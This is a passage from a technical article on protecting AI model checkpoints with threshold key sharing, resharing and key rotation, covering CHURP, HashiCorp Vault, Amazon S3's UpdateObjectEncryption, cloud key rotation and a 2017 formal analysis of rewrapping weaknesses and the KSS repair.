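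Schultz also argues for replacing machines even after they have been repaired. An intruder may have copied the private keys that identify a machine on the network, and would still have them after the software is reinstalled. The machine therefore needs new keys, and the others may as well treat it as a new member. Schultz suggests choosing replacements that joined the system only recently, because an attacker has had less time to compromise them. Another option is to keep the new group's membership secret until just before the handoff.

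### Stopping an old custodian from changing the key

According to Schultz, Desmedt and Jajodia's scheme gave the new shareholders no way to verify what they received. Custodian 1 in the toy example could exploit this by dealing 3 + 4x instead of 30 + 4x. The new custodians would then hold 1, 14 and 27, which lie on the line 11 + 13x, so every pair would reconstruct the same wrong key, 11. The real key would be lost once the old custodians erased their shares.

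The commitment check from the refresh protocol does not catch this, because it only tests whether the values lie on the line custodian 1 committed to, and 3 + 4x is a valid line. In a refresh, the constant term must be zero, so the custodians can leave it out of the check, but in a resharing it must equal the old custodian's weighted share, which the new custodians are not allowed to see.

The new custodians can compare commitments instead. In the toy example, a commitment is a power of 7 modulo 311. The commitment to custodian 1's old share is 7¹⁵, which is 20. The share's weight is 2, so the new custodians square 20 to get 400, which is 89 modulo 311. An honest custodian 1 commits to the constant term 30 with 7³⁰, which is also 89. The dishonest version gives 7³, which is 32, so the new custodians reject it.

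This comparison no longer works with hiding commitments, which suit a wrapping key better, because each commitment includes a random number that makes two commitments to the same value look unrelated. Sharma and Srivastava therefore have each old custodian give the others a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the new polynomial's constant term equals the custodian's certified share for the current epoch multiplied by its public weight. If the custodian only proved separately that it knew the contents of each commitment, the contents could still differ.

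A newcomer also needs the correct commitments to the old shares, since it has no record of its own. In the PIVOT design, the servers sign a certificate each epoch containing the commitments to the current polynomial, from which anyone can calculate the commitment to each share. If a newcomer accepted a forged certificate, the proofs would show only that the old custodians had reshared some other key.

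*Giskard* (2026), a design for combining results in decentralised machine learning, uses the same resharing step without this zero-knowledge proof. Old members split their unweighted shares, and an error-correcting code on the honest members' values guarantees that each old member has split its true share. Each receiver then weights the values it holds and adds them up. The error correction requires more honest members, because the polynomial's degree must be less than a quarter of the committee's size. A threshold of three uses a polynomial of degree two, so it would need at least nine custodians. For a group of five, the proofs seem the better choice.

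Detecting a false contribution is also less useful if nobody can tell who sent it. Wong, Wang and Wing published a verifiable version of Desmedt and Jajodia's method in 2002, but Schultz found two weaknesses. The protocol relied on all new shareholders staying honest throughout, and they could not tell which old shareholder had sent bad data, so they had to restart with different sets of old shareholders until they found an entirely honest one. With two dishonest custodians out of five, only one of the ten possible sets of three is entirely honest. Trying all ten is manageable, but a group of 100 with a threshold of 51 has about 10²⁹ possible sets. In the PIVOT protocol, each old custodian's proof can be checked separately, so a failed proof identifies the custodian who sent it.

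### What a handoff costs

Maram and colleagues tested CHURP on up to about 1,000 Amazon cloud machines. With about 100 members, a handoff took 2.92 seconds when all machines were in the same region and 4.54 seconds when they were spread over North America, Asia and Europe. With 1,001 members in one region, it took about three minutes. These times are averages over runs in which nobody cheated and a trusted machine stood in for the blockchain. Using the Ethereum blockchain would have added about 15 seconds per write at the time.

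Maram and colleagues also implemented the fault-free version of Schultz's protocol for comparison. For a committee of 100, that protocol sent about 5.3 GB between members, roughly 2,300 times CHURP's 2.3 MB. Traffic grows with the fourth power of committee size in Schultz's protocol and with the square in CHURP.

This advantage matters much less when there are only a few custodians. Schultz's protocol works on networks with unlimited message delays and therefore needs at least seven custodians for a threshold of three. With seven custodians, the formulas that Maram and colleagues fitted to the two protocols give about 129 KB and 13 KB. Even the exponential protocol by Zhou and co-authors needed only 3.4 MB for a threshold of three in a test that Schultz cites, but 220 MB for a threshold of four.

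Sharma and Srivastava give formulas for the resources their protocol uses, but no measurements. To pass a key from one three-of-five group to another, three old custodians would publish nine commitments and three proofs and send fifteen private values. All of these protocols transfer very little data compared with a 2 TB checkpoint. The main work for a developer is getting enough custodians to take part at the agreed time and verify who the newcomers are.

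### Custodians who miss the handoff

A custodian who is offline during a handoff still has a valid old share, and former members may be able to trick that custodian into giving it away. Schultz calls this an isolation attack. With seven custodians and a threshold of three, it would go as follows:

1. The attacker takes over two custodians and steals their shares, then cuts a third, honest custodian off from the network.
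2. The others complete the handoff to a new group and erase their old shares.
3. The attacker takes over two of these former custodians. They have no shares left, but they still have the private keys with which they used to sign messages.
4. The four compromised machines contact the isolated custodian and run a second handoff, in which the attacker knows all the random values that are supposed to disguise the shares.
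5. The isolated custodian sends what it believes are disguised values, and the attacker works out its share. With the two stolen earlier, that makes three.

Schultz's remedy is forward-secure signatures. At the end of each epoch, a custodian updates its signing key so that the new key cannot sign messages for earlier epochs. Someone who later takes over the machine cannot impersonate a member of the old group.

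This works for machines that were honest when the epoch ended, but a dishonest leaver can keep the old signing key as well as the old share. Closing the leaver's account at the moment of the handoff therefore helps somewhat, provided every remaining custodian hears about it. Five people who know one another can reduce the danger further by confirming each handoff by phone. A custodian whose machine has been offline should be suspicious of any request to reshare an old epoch.

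### Resharing and rekeying in use

The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, runs a public randomness service called drand. Its members jointly sign a new random value at regular intervals, and users check the signature against the group's public key. When members join or leave, the League reshares the signing key, so the public key stays the same and users don't have to update their software. Resharing a wrapping key similarly keeps the data keys wrapped under it valid, so the developer doesn't have to rewrap them.

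*0023 keymanager secret sharing*, a design document from the Oasis blockchain project, describes periodic CHURP handoffs for the network's key manager. A handoff begins when enough time has passed since the last one and enough machines have applied to join the new committee. The applicants validate the values they receive and check the data they use for validation against the blockchain's record. The design postpones adding a method for identifying who sent corrupted shares, because it would take a lot of computation.

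HashiCorp Vault, a program that companies use to store passwords and keys, handles departures by replacing the key instead of resharing it. By default, it splits the key that unlocks its storage among five custodians with a threshold of three. Its "rekey" command looks like resharing to the custodians, because a quorum enters its old shares and Vault issues new ones. The Vault server generates the new key and splits it, so a single machine briefly holds the whole key, which resharing avoids. In return, old shares no longer open the live storage, even if three departed custodians combine theirs, though they still open any backup made before the rekey.

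Vault's "rotate" command creates a new encryption key for data that Vault writes from then on, and Vault keeps the earlier keys so that it can read existing data. The command doesn't change the custodians' shares, so running it after a custodian resigns leaves that person's share as useful as it was before. Of the four operations, "rekey" is closest to rewrapping, and "rotate" is like using a fresh data key for each new checkpoint. Neither command re-encrypts stored data.

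### What leavers can still do

After a resharing, enough old shares from the same set can still recover the key. If custodians 1 and 2 in the toy example kept 15 and 23, they can recover it years later, however many groups have held the key since. Maram and colleagues require the old members to delete their shares after a handoff, and Sharma and Srivastava assume secure erasure in their proof. As with a refresh, neither protocol can check that the old shares were deleted.

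Resharing after every departure helps only partly. Suppose that three of the original five custodians leave in 2027, 2028 and 2029, and that the developer reshares the key after each departure. If each kept only their last share, the three shares come from different epochs and cannot be combined to rebuild the wrapping key. But the second and third to leave may also have kept the shares they held before the 2027 resharing. All three would then have shares from the same epoch and could rebuild the key.

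To shut this group out, the developer needs a new wrapping key that is independent of the old one. The current custodians split the new key into shares, rewrap every data key under it and destroy the old wrapped copies. This is enough if the former custodians never copied the wrapped data keys. If they might have, the developer also has to re-encrypt the checkpoints under new data keys, which protects only checkpoints whose old ciphertext the former custodians haven't already taken.

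A cautious rule would be to change the wrapping key before the number of custodians who have left since the last change reaches the threshold. It may be sensible to change it one departure earlier, because a current custodian who kept old shares, or an intruder who found a current custodian's old backup, could supply the missing share.

A person who once saw the whole key doesn't need anyone else's share to misuse it after leaving. That person might be the engineer who ran the ceremony that created the key, or an administrator of a machine that assembled it during a recovery drill. Neither resharing nor a refresh helps in this case, so the developer should replace the wrapping key as soon as the person leaves, as it would after a theft. If the person could also have seen data keys, the checkpoints encrypted under those keys need re-encryption too.

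Maram and colleagues note that protocols like theirs do not aim to change the secret, although they consider such changes easy to add. Generating and splitting a new wrapping key is quick, but finding every data key that the old one protects and wrapping it again is harder.

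## Amazon S3's 2026 operation for changing a key without moving the data

A developer that replaces its wrapping key has to wrap every existing data key again. Amazon Web Services (AWS) now does this on request in S3, its storage service, which stores files as "objects". AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (January 29, 2026) announced the operation, called UpdateObjectEncryption. Before that, a customer had to read an object and write it again to change its key, according to AWS's older guidance on key rotation. In the running example, that meant rewriting 14 TB per checkpoint.

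### How S3 replaces the wrapped data key

S3 encrypts each object under a data key and stores that data key with the object, encrypted under a wrapping key. By default, S3 manages the wrapping key. A customer can instead choose a key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which performs operations with the key and lets the customer decide who may use it. According to AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data*, UpdateObjectEncryption can switch an object from S3's own keys to a KMS key, or from one KMS key to another. It can also turn on Bucket Keys, which reduce the number of calls S3 makes to KMS.

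A move between two KMS keys goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer sends a request that names the object and the new KMS key.
2. KMS decrypts the wrapped data key with the old KMS key and encrypts it under the new one.
3. S3 stores the new wrapped data key in place of the old one.

The second step probably uses KMS's ReEncrypt operation, since the developer needs permission for it. AWS's *re_encrypt* describes an operation that decrypts a ciphertext and re-encrypts it entirely within KMS, so the plain data key would not have to leave KMS during the change. AWS also calls the change atomic, so a program reading the checkpoint at that moment finds either the old wrapping or the new one.

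The operation typically takes milliseconds at any object size. S3 doesn't copy the encrypted data, and a wrapped data key is about the same size for a 1 MB file as for a 14 TB checkpoint.

S3 can also rewrap the key of an archived checkpoint without restoring it first, because rewrapping doesn't involve the checkpoint's contents. Customers must restore an object in S3's cheapest storage classes, Glacier Flexible Retrieval and Glacier Deep Archive, before they can read it, which can take hours. Rewrapping also preserves the object's creation and last-modified dates, so a rule that archives or deletes checkpoints after a certain age keeps counting from the original upload, whereas a rewritten copy would restart the count.

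The running example's split wrapping key can't be used directly with this operation, because UpdateObjectEncryption accepts only KMS keys, and KMS needs the whole key to use it. The custodians could create a key, import it into KMS and keep their shares as a backup, but then anyone with the right AWS permissions could decrypt checkpoints without asking three custodians.

To keep the threshold, the developer has to encrypt the checkpoint before upload with a data key that the custodians wrap. S3 then adds its own outer layer of encryption, and UpdateObjectEncryption changes the wrapping of that layer only. The developer still has to rewrap its own data keys with the custodians' help.

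### From one checkpoint to a whole archive

S3 used to limit objects to 5 TB, so a 14 TB checkpoint needed at least three. In December 2025, AWS raised the limit to 50 TB everywhere except in the GovCloud regions for US government work (*Amazon S3 increases the maximum object size to 50 TB*, 2025). The checkpoint now fits in one object, and one request can rewrap it. The developer still has to upload it in parts and download it with several requests, because a single download request can return at most 5 TB, according to AWS's *Document history*. That download limit doesn't affect rewrapping, which transfers none of the contents.

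However, if 1,000 GPU processes each save a 14 GB shard as a separate object, rewrapping the checkpoint takes 1,000 requests. An archive of 300 such checkpoints contains 300,000 objects and 4.2 petabytes of data.

For an archive like this, the developer can use S3 Batch Operations, which applies one operation to a long list of objects. According to AWS's *Update object encryption*, a job can include up to 20 billion objects, so one job is enough. The developer can supply the list or have S3 generate it, for example by selecting all objects in a bucket that are encrypted under a particular KMS key. S3 then sends the individual requests and produces a completion report.

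AWS charges for each request at the upload-request rate for its standard storage class, so the charge for these requests depends on the number of objects, not their size. With one object per checkpoint, the same archive would need 300 requests instead of 300,000.

The operation is atomic for each object but not for the archive as a whole. While the job runs, some shards of a checkpoint may be under the new KMS key and others still under the old one, so a machine that loads the checkpoint needs permission to use both.

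By default, the new KMS key must belong to the same AWS account as the bucket. A developer that keeps its keys in a separate account, so that storage administrators cannot control them, must first ask AWS Support for an exception, and both accounts must belong to the same AWS organisation. The default also prevents an intruder with stolen storage credentials from locking the developer out by rewrapping its checkpoints under a key in the intruder's own account.

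### Copies that keep the old wrapping

One request rewraps one version of one object in one bucket. Several common storage features create copies that it leaves under the old key.

Versioning is probably the easiest detail to overlook. When it is on, S3 keeps the earlier version of an object each time somebody overwrites it, and a request without a version ID applies only to the current version. If a training job saves its state every hour to an object called "latest", the bucket contains 300 versions of it after 300 hours. A request that gives only the name rewraps the newest and leaves 299 under the old key. To rewrap them all, the developer needs a list that includes the version IDs.

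The request fails if the object is protected by Object Lock, which stops people from deleting or overwriting an object version, either for a fixed retention period or under a legal hold, which has no end date. Object Lock makes sense for checkpoints because an intruder who cannot steal a model may still try to destroy it. If the object is under a legal hold or a retention period in "governance" mode, an authorised administrator can remove the lock, rewrap the data key and lock the object again, but the checkpoint is easier to delete while it is unlocked.

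In "compliance" mode, nobody can remove the lock before the retention period ends. If the developer locks a checkpoint for seven years in January 2026 and replaces the wrapping key in 2028, the old wrapping stays in S3 until at least January 2033. The developer can make a second copy under a new key, but the locked original still opens with the old one. Deleting the old KMS key would make the original unreadable, but that may defeat the purpose of the lock, especially if the law requires the developer to keep the data.

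Many customers have S3 automatically copy new objects to a second bucket, often in another region, in case they lose the first. UpdateObjectEncryption doesn't trigger this copying, so the replica keeps its existing wrapping until the developer sends a separate request for it. The replica may also use its own KMS key, in which case the developer has two keys to replace.

S3 also rejects the request for objects encrypted with customer-provided keys. The customer sends the key with every upload and download, and S3 doesn't keep it, so S3 can't do the rewrapping on its own. AWS said in its *Advanced notice* that it would turn this option off by default for new buckets from April 6, 2026. The operation also excludes unencrypted objects and those with AWS's dual-layer encryption. Customers can't use it to switch an object from a KMS key back to S3's own keys either.

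According to AWS's technical reference, *UpdateObjectEncryption*, the operation does not support directory buckets or S3 on Outposts, which runs on AWS equipment at the customer's own site. Some developers may use directory buckets for recent checkpoints because they are faster.

Forgotten versions and replicas matter most when the developer wants to delete the old KMS key. If it deletes the key while one of these copies still depends on it, that copy becomes permanently unreadable. If it keeps the key, anyone who can still use the key and has access to the copy can read the checkpoint. The developer could first list the objects under the old key in every bucket, then disable the key for a few months before deleting it. Any program that still needs the key would fail during that time, and the developer could re-enable the key. The lists are still necessary because disabling the key would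 not reveal archived checkpoints that nobody tries to read in those months.

### Automatic rotation at AWS and Google

Automatic key rotation in the AWS and Google Cloud key services creates a new key for future use but does not rewrap existing data keys.

According to AWS's *Rotate Amazon KMS keys*, automatic rotation, once a customer turns it on, creates new key material (the secret value behind the KMS key) every 365 days by default. The key's identifier and permissions stay the same. KMS encrypts with the newest material and keeps all the older material for decryption. After five annual rotations, KMS holds six sets of material, and a checkpoint encrypted in the first year still depends on the first set.

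If AWS generated the key material, the customer can remove an old set only by deleting the entire KMS key. Customers who import their own key material can delete one set, but the KMS key then stops working until they import it again. To retire old material permanently, a customer therefore needs a separate KMS key and a way to switch the objects to it. AWS calls switching to a separate key "manual rotation", and in *Rotate keys manually* it tells customers to keep the original key enabled so that KMS can decrypt older data. Once the developer rewraps an object version with UpdateObjectEncryption, that version no longer depends on the original key.

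AWS recommends against rotating KMS keys unless a regulation, contract or company policy requires it. AWS argues that rotation "doesn't provide any additional security benefits" because KMS retains the old key material. Google Cloud instead recommends rotating keys automatically on a regular schedule, partly because this limits how many messages a stolen key can decrypt.

Google's argument is correct for new checkpoints, since someone who stole last year's key material could not use it to unwrap this year's data keys. AWS considers such a theft very unlikely because of how it designed KMS. The disagreement doesn't affect existing checkpoints, because neither provider's rotation changes which key material unwraps their data keys.

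Theft of the key material is also less likely than theft of an employee's credentials. An intruder with those credentials can ask KMS to decrypt data keys without seeing the KMS key. The developer has to revoke the intruder's access to stop this, because automatic rotation leaves the permissions unchanged and KMS picks the right key material for each request.

Google calls each set of key material a key version. Earlier versions stay active, and Google charges for them, until the customer destroys them. Unlike AWS, Google lets customers destroy one version and keep using the key, but they first have to make sure nothing depends on that version.

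The effect of key rotation on existing data depends on the service. Google Cloud's *CMEK key rotation* explains that objects in Cloud Storage, Google's counterpart to S3, keep the key version they started with. In Firestore, a database, and Dataflow, a data processing service, Google automatically rewraps the existing data keys under the new version, but it doesn't do this for checkpoints in Cloud Storage.

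The two companies also give different advice about a suspected compromise. AWS's rotation guide warns that rotation does not reduce the harm from a compromised data key, but it has no procedure for a compromised KMS key. Google tells customers to disable the suspect version and revoke access to it as soon as possible, but Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* tells them to re-encrypt the data first and then disable the old version or schedule its destruction.

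A customer cannot follow Google's advice to disable a key version and then re-encrypt the data, because a disabled version cannot decrypt the data. One solution is to immediately revoke access for every account except one, re-encrypt the data with that account, and then disable the version. Google's procedure re-encrypts whatever the customer encrypted with the cloud key, so if that was a data key, the procedure only rewraps it.

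### What an auditor can conclude

AWS presents UpdateObjectEncryption mainly as a way to meet audit and compliance requirements, including customers' own rules on key rotation. An auditor can check the result by looking up which key S3 currently lists for the object. The batch job's completion report lists which updates succeeded and which failed, and the individual requests appear in S3's access logs and in CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, if the developer has turned on that logging. The last-modified date doesn't show the change because the operation preserves it.

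A successful rewrap means that the data key for that object version is now encrypted under the new KMS key. The request must give the new key's full identifier because AWS doesn't accept an alias, which an administrator can later point at a different key. Reading the checkpoint through S3 now requires permission to use the new KMS key, so a former employee who can use only the old one can no longer read it, even if they still have access to the bucket.

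This improves access control, especially for objects that were previously under S3's own keys. With those keys, permission to read an object is enough, because S3 decrypts it automatically. With a KMS key, the reader needs a second permission, which a different administrator can control.

The auditor cannot conclude that the checkpoint has a new data key. Anyone with the existing data key and a copy of the ciphertext can still read the checkpoint. Researchers analysed this weakness formally in 2017.

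In S3, however, an outsider would find it hard to get either the ciphertext or the wrapped data key, because S3 decrypts an object before sending it and gives the customer neither. To copy both, someone would have to work inside AWS's storage systems or break into them. A thief with stolen customer credentials would more likely download the checkpoint already decrypted, and no key change affects that copy. After a suspected theft, an auditor therefore needs the download records from before the rewrap more than the record of the rewrap itself.

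Rewrapping doesn't reset the data key's age under a rotation policy, so the re-encryption deadline under NIST's current guidance stays the same. S3 preserves the creation date, so an auditor can use it to estimate the data key's age.

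## The 2017 analysis of what rewrapping leaves exposed

Cloud customers were rewrapping data keys years before S3 added the feature for stored objects. Four cryptographers examined the practice in *Key Rotation for Authenticated Encryption* (Everspaugh, Paterson and colleagues, 2017) and knew of no earlier attempt to define what security it provides. They thought it debatable whether rewrapping rotates keys at all, since the data key stays the same, although it seemed to satisfy the regulations of the time.

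The 2017 analysis found two weaknesses in rewrapping. The wrapped copy contains the whole data key, a problem that a small change to the format can fix. The data key also never changes, and the format change doesn't help with that.

### A model of ordinary rewrapping

Everspaugh and colleagues call ordinary envelope encryption AE-hybrid, where AE stands for authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM. If E(k, m) means the encryption of m under the key k, a client stores a checkpoint m by choosing a random data key x and sending the storage host two pieces:

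- the header, E(k, x), which is the data key wrapped under the wrapping key k
- the body, E(x, m), which is the checkpoint encrypted under the data key.

To change the wrapping key, the client fetches the header, rewraps x and sends back a new header, leaving the body unchanged.

In this model, the client holds the wrapping keys, and the host should never be able to read the data. In the running example, the client is the custodians and the machine that does the rewrapping for them.

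### Three security goals

Everspaugh and colleagues define security through games between an attacker and a system with several wrapping keys. The attacker receives some of these keys at the start, and the rest stay secret. The attacker can then ask the system to encrypt messages and to move ciphertexts from one wrapping key to another, within limits that rule out trivial attacks.

In the test for UP-IND, the confidentiality goal, the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encryption of one of them under a secret key, and has to work out which one it is. The attacker may not move the whole ciphertext to a stolen key, because it could then decrypt the message, but it does get the new header. Everspaugh and colleagues allow access to the header because an intruder who takes over the client's machine can start a key change, and the host will respond by sending a header.

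To break integrity (UP-INT), an attacker has to produce a new ciphertext that decrypts without an error under a secret key. Resubmitting a ciphertext that the system created or properly rotated doesn't count.

The strictest goal, re-encryption indistinguishability (UP-REENC), is that nothing an attacker could learn from a ciphertext and its wrapping key before a rotation should help them attack the rotated version. In the game that defines this goal, the attacker submits two ciphertexts of equal length, the system rotates one of them to a secret key, and the attacker has to tell which one was rotated.

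### One stolen wrapping key is enough

AE-hybrid fails the confidentiality game after two requests:

1. The attacker submits two messages and receives one of them encrypted under a secret wrapping key, k₁. The header is E(k₁, x) and the body is E(x, m).
2. It asks the system to move this ciphertext to k₂, a wrapping key it has stolen. The system withholds the full result but returns the new header, E(k₂, x).
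3. The attacker decrypts the new header with k₂, which gives it x, and uses x to open the body it received in the first step.

This works every time, and the attacker never needs k₁. (The published proof has the attacker request a rewrapping token in the second step, which the game's own rules would refuse. The attack works if it requests a re-encryption instead, as here.)

The same thing could happen to a checkpoint over several years. Suppose an intruder copies the 2 TB of encrypted weights in 2027 but cannot get the wrapping key. In 2028, the developer replaces the wrapping key and tightens access to the storage. In 2029, the intruder breaks into the rewrapping machine and obtains the new wrapping key and the new header, which is less than 100 bytes. The header contains the same data key as in 2027, so the intruder can decrypt the old copy without accessing the storage again. The rotation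 made the stolen copy easier to decrypt, because either of two wrapping keys can now unwrap its data key.

The forgery begins the same way. The attacker gets a ciphertext rewrapped under a stolen key and uses that key to extract the data key. The attacker then encrypts a different message under the data key and attaches the original header, which is still wrapped under the secret key. The result decrypts without error.

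For example, a developer might share a checkpoint with a partner by wrapping its data key under the partner's wrapping key. If a thief gets the partner's key, they can unwrap the data key from the partner's header and encrypt altered weights with it. If the thief can also write to the developer's storage, they could replace the body there and leave the header unchanged. The developer's software would accept the altered model, even though nobody stole the developer's wrapping key. Putting the checkpoint's identifier and segment numbers in GCM's additional data field wouldn't prevent this, because anyone with the data key can produce valid tags for those too.

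Everspaugh and colleagues could prove AE-hybrid secure only if the attacker has no wrapping keys. They note that this guarantee isn't very interesting, since people rotate keys to stay secure after a key is compromised. AE-hybrid also provably satisfies an earlier confidentiality definition by Boneh and co-authors, but that definition doesn't cover the problem, because under it the attacker never sees a header after it has been moved to a stolen key.

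### KSS, a cheap repair

Everspaugh and colleagues' repair, KSS, splits the data key between the header and the storage (the last two letters stand for "secret sharing"). It uses exclusive-or, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Applying the same string twice cancels it out. The client stores a checkpoint as follows:

1. It picks a random data key x and a random string b of the same length, and computes a = x ⊕ b.
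2. It encrypts the checkpoint under x. It also computes a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint that in practice no other file will share, and encrypts that under x too.
3. It wraps a and the encrypted hash together under the wrapping key to make the header. The host stores b beside the encrypted checkpoint.

To read the checkpoint, the client unwraps a, combines it with b to get x, decrypts the data and checks the hash. A rotation changes both parts of the data key:

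1. The client fetches the header and unwraps a and the encrypted hash.
2. It picks a fresh random string r and wraps a ⊕ r, with the same encrypted hash, under the new wrapping key.
3. It sends the new header and r to the host, which replaces b with b ⊕ r.

With a toy data key of 1011 and r = 0101, the parts change like this:

| | Part in the header (a) | Part beside the data (b) | a ⊕ b |
|---|---|---|---|
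| Before the rotation | 1101 | 0110 | 1011 |
| After the rotation | 1000 | 0011 | 1011 |
| New header, old storage copy | 1000 | 0110 | 1110 |

The last row shows what the intruder in the example would have in 2029. The old copy of the checkpoint comes with the old b, which doesn't match the new header, so the intruder gets 1110 instead of the data key. This is a small version of the 1995 share refresh, with the header and the storage as the two custodians and a threshold of two.

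It also depends on erasure in the same way. Anyone who recorded r during the rotation can combine it with 1110 to recover 1011, so the host has to discard r as well as the old b. An old copy with the old header and the old b also remains readable to anyone who later obtains the old wrapping key.

The encrypted hash prevents the forgery. A thief with the data key can still encrypt altered weights under it, but the hash of those weights won't match the one in the header, and the thief cannot change the header without the wrapping key. Everspaugh and colleagues encrypt the hash so that someone who can open only the header cannot use the hash to check a guess about the contents.

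Everspaugh and colleagues prove that KSS meets the confidentiality and integrity goals however many other wrapping keys the attacker has stolen. An attacker could defeat it only by breaking the underlying encryption or finding two inputs with the same hash. Rotation takes almost as little work as before, since the host only updates the header and a 32-byte string.

In the running example, KSS would also keep the plain data keys off the machine that rewraps the 300 checkpoints for the custodians. That machine handles all 300 keys in ordinary rewrapping, but with KSS it handles only the header parts, which look random to anyone who doesn't also have the strings kept in storage. An intruder on the machine would have to break into the storage as well to get the keys.

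The hash would need some adaptation for large checkpoints, because a loader that reads a checkpoint in segments cannot verify a hash of the whole file until it has read everything. The developer could instead hash each segment, combine the results in a tree of hashes and put only the top hash in the header. This should be safe, because the integrity proof mainly requires that finding two inputs with the same hash be infeasible. GCM's existing tags cannot replace these hashes, since someone who knows the data key can construct different data with the same tag. But a developer should be careful about inventing variants of the scheme, since Everspaugh and colleagues' first version of KSS had a bug, which they acknowledge discussing with the conference's reviewers.

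### Copying 32 bytes instead of 2 TB

KSS doesn't meet the strictest goal, because the data key stays the same through every rotation. Everspaugh and colleagues illustrate the danger with what they call an exfiltration attack:

1. An intruder gets into both the key server and the storage for a short time.
2. For each ciphertext, the intruder combines the two parts of the data key and copies the result out.
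3. The organisation discovers the breach, removes the intruder, creates new wrapping keys and rotates every ciphertext to them.
4. The intruder later obtains the rotated ciphertext and decrypts it with the copied data key.

The number of rotations in the third step makes no difference. The attack also works against AE-hybrid, where the intruder only has to unwrap the header.

Everspaugh and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that the later decryption reveals nothing new, because the intruder had both the wrapping keys and the ciphertexts during the breach and could have read everything then. Their confidentiality definition is consistent with this objection, since it doesn't cover data that was under a stolen key.

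They reply that an intruder who wants the plaintext has to copy all of it out during the breach, whereas one who takes the data key needs to copy only the key. In the running example, the weights are 2 TB and the key is 32 bytes, a factor of more than 60 billion. Copying the weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take almost four and a half hours, and someone might notice. The key fits in a single network packet, so a limit on outbound traffic that would slow the theft of the weights wouldn't stop the theft of the key. For the archive of 300 full checkpoints, the data keys total 9,600 bytes, while the checkpoints total 4.2 petabytes and would take more than a year to copy over the same connection.

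The reply is convincing, but the intruder still needs the ciphertext to use the key. They have only postponed the 2 TB transfer, because a model isn't much use without nearly all of its weights. With a database, they could take just a few valuable records. The intruder's advantage is being able to choose when and where to get the ciphertext. A replica in another region or a discarded backup disk may be much less well guarded than the machines that handle decrypted weights, because its owner considers encrypted data safe. The intruder may also have copied the ciphertext before the breach.

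If the developer encrypts each checkpoint with a new data key, the copied keys decrypt only the checkpoints that existed at the time of the breach, which may lose value as the developer trains better models. If the developer reuses one data key throughout a training run, a thief who copies it halfway through can also read the finished model.

Everspaugh and colleagues designed the re-encryption game rather than model the exfiltration attack directly, because games in which an attacker sees the plaintext in one period and forgets it in the next are complex and hard to reason about. Any scheme that the exfiltration attack defeats also fails the re-encryption game. The attacker encrypts two different messages under a stolen wrapping key, notes their data keys, submits both ciphertexts and tries the data keys on whichever one comes back re-encrypted. With AE-hybrid and KSS, the attacker can compare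 ciphertexts without decrypting them, because the encrypted message is identical before and after the rotation. Their third scheme, ReCrypt, meets all three goals by changing the data key as well, but it is about a thousand times slower than conventional encryption.

### When the storage provider does the rewrapping

In the 2017 model, the client keeps the keys and doesn't trust the host. With S3's UpdateObjectEncryption, AWS plays both roles.

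Because S3 doesn't give customers the encrypted body, the header or the data key, a thief with a customer's credentials can't use the two-request attack, or steal a 32-byte data key and come back later for the checkpoint. The thief has to download all 2 TB while the credentials still work. The findings still apply to an intruder inside AWS's systems. If S3 used KSS, someone who broke into KMS alone would no longer find whole data keys there, but KSS wouldn't protect the customer from AWS, which would hold both parts of each key.

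By contrast, all the 2017 findings apply to a developer that keeps the three-of-five threshold by encrypting checkpoints before upload, because this developer is the client in the 2017 model and AWS is the untrusted host. S3 removes only its own outer layer of encryption, so anyone with permission to read the object can download the inner ciphertext, along with its header if the developer stores the two together. The plain data key also appears on each machine that saves or loads the checkpoint, where an intruder can copy it. The extra layer prevents AWS and anyone who has only AWS permissions from decrypting the checkpoint, but it makes the 32-byte theft possible. The developer should therefore treat a break-in on a machine that handled plain data keys as a theft of those keys, and re-encrypt the affected checkpoints instead of just rewrapping their keys.

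The integrity finding hardly matters for server-side encryption, because someone with write access to the bucket can upload a different model and S3 will encrypt it correctly. A developer that wants to detect this has to sign its checkpoints or keep their hashes somewhere else. Binding the header to the body is important with client-side encryption, and AWS's own software recently had a flaw in this binding.

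AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* describes the flaw in libraries for six programming languages, which customers use to encrypt data before sending it to S3. The libraries can store the wrapped data key in a separate "instruction file" instead of the object's metadata. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-14763* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, someone with write access to the bucket may then be able to introduce a new wrapped key that decrypts the object to different plaintext. INCIBE rates the flaw as medium severity and advises users of the Java library to upgrade to version 4.0.0 or later. GitLab's *CVE-2025-14762* (2025), an advisory on the Ruby library, links the problem to the "Invisible Salamanders" attack, in which someone prepares a ciphertext that decrypts validly under two different keys.

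This attack is the reverse of the 2017 forgery, since the attacker replaces the header and keeps the body. The hash in KSS might not stop it, because an attacker who can create valid wrapped keys could make two headers for the same body, each with the hash of the plaintext its key produces. The defence is key commitment, which ensures that a ciphertext opens under only one key. AES-GCM doesn't provide this by itself, so a developer that stores wrapped keys in separate files should add it.

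### What practitioners made of it

Everspaugh presented the findings to security practitioners at the ShmooCon conference in January 2019. In the abstract for the talk, *Un-f\*$#ing Cloud Storage Encryption*, Everspaugh (2019) called the rotation schemes then in use "either infeasible or insecure" and promised two replacements with different trade-offs between security and speed. For a large checkpoint, that criticism seems too harsh on ordinary rewrapping, which still shuts out a former employee who can use only the old wrapping key.

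AWS gives the same warning about compromised data keys in its rotation guide, and an answer on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer site, recommends re-encrypting the data under new keys. In the running example, that means rewriting all 2 TB of weights, unless the storage host can change the data key without decrypting them.

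## Proxy re-encryption and updatable encryption at checkpoint size

Ordinary re-encryption exposes the weights to the machine that does it, because that machine has to decrypt them first. Two families of encryption avoid this by letting a storage host move ciphertext to a new key without seeing the contents. Proxy re-encryption converts public-key ciphertexts, and for large files it normally changes only the wrapping of the data key. Updatable encryption changes the encrypted file itself. One early version would need months of computing to process the running example's 2 TB of weights, and a much faster one makes the checkpoint slower to read after every rotation.

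### Converting a ciphertext between two keys

Ateniese, Fu and colleagues (2005), in *Improved Proxy Re-Encryption Schemes with Applications to Secure Distributed Storage*, trace proxy re-encryption to Blaze, Bleumer and Strauss, who proposed in 1998 that a semi-trusted server, the proxy, could convert Alice's ciphertexts into ciphertexts for Bob without learning what they contain. Alice might want to let Bob read her encrypted email for a while without giving him or the mail server her private key. In a key rotation, the developer holds both keys, with the old wrapping key as Alice's and the new one as Bob's.

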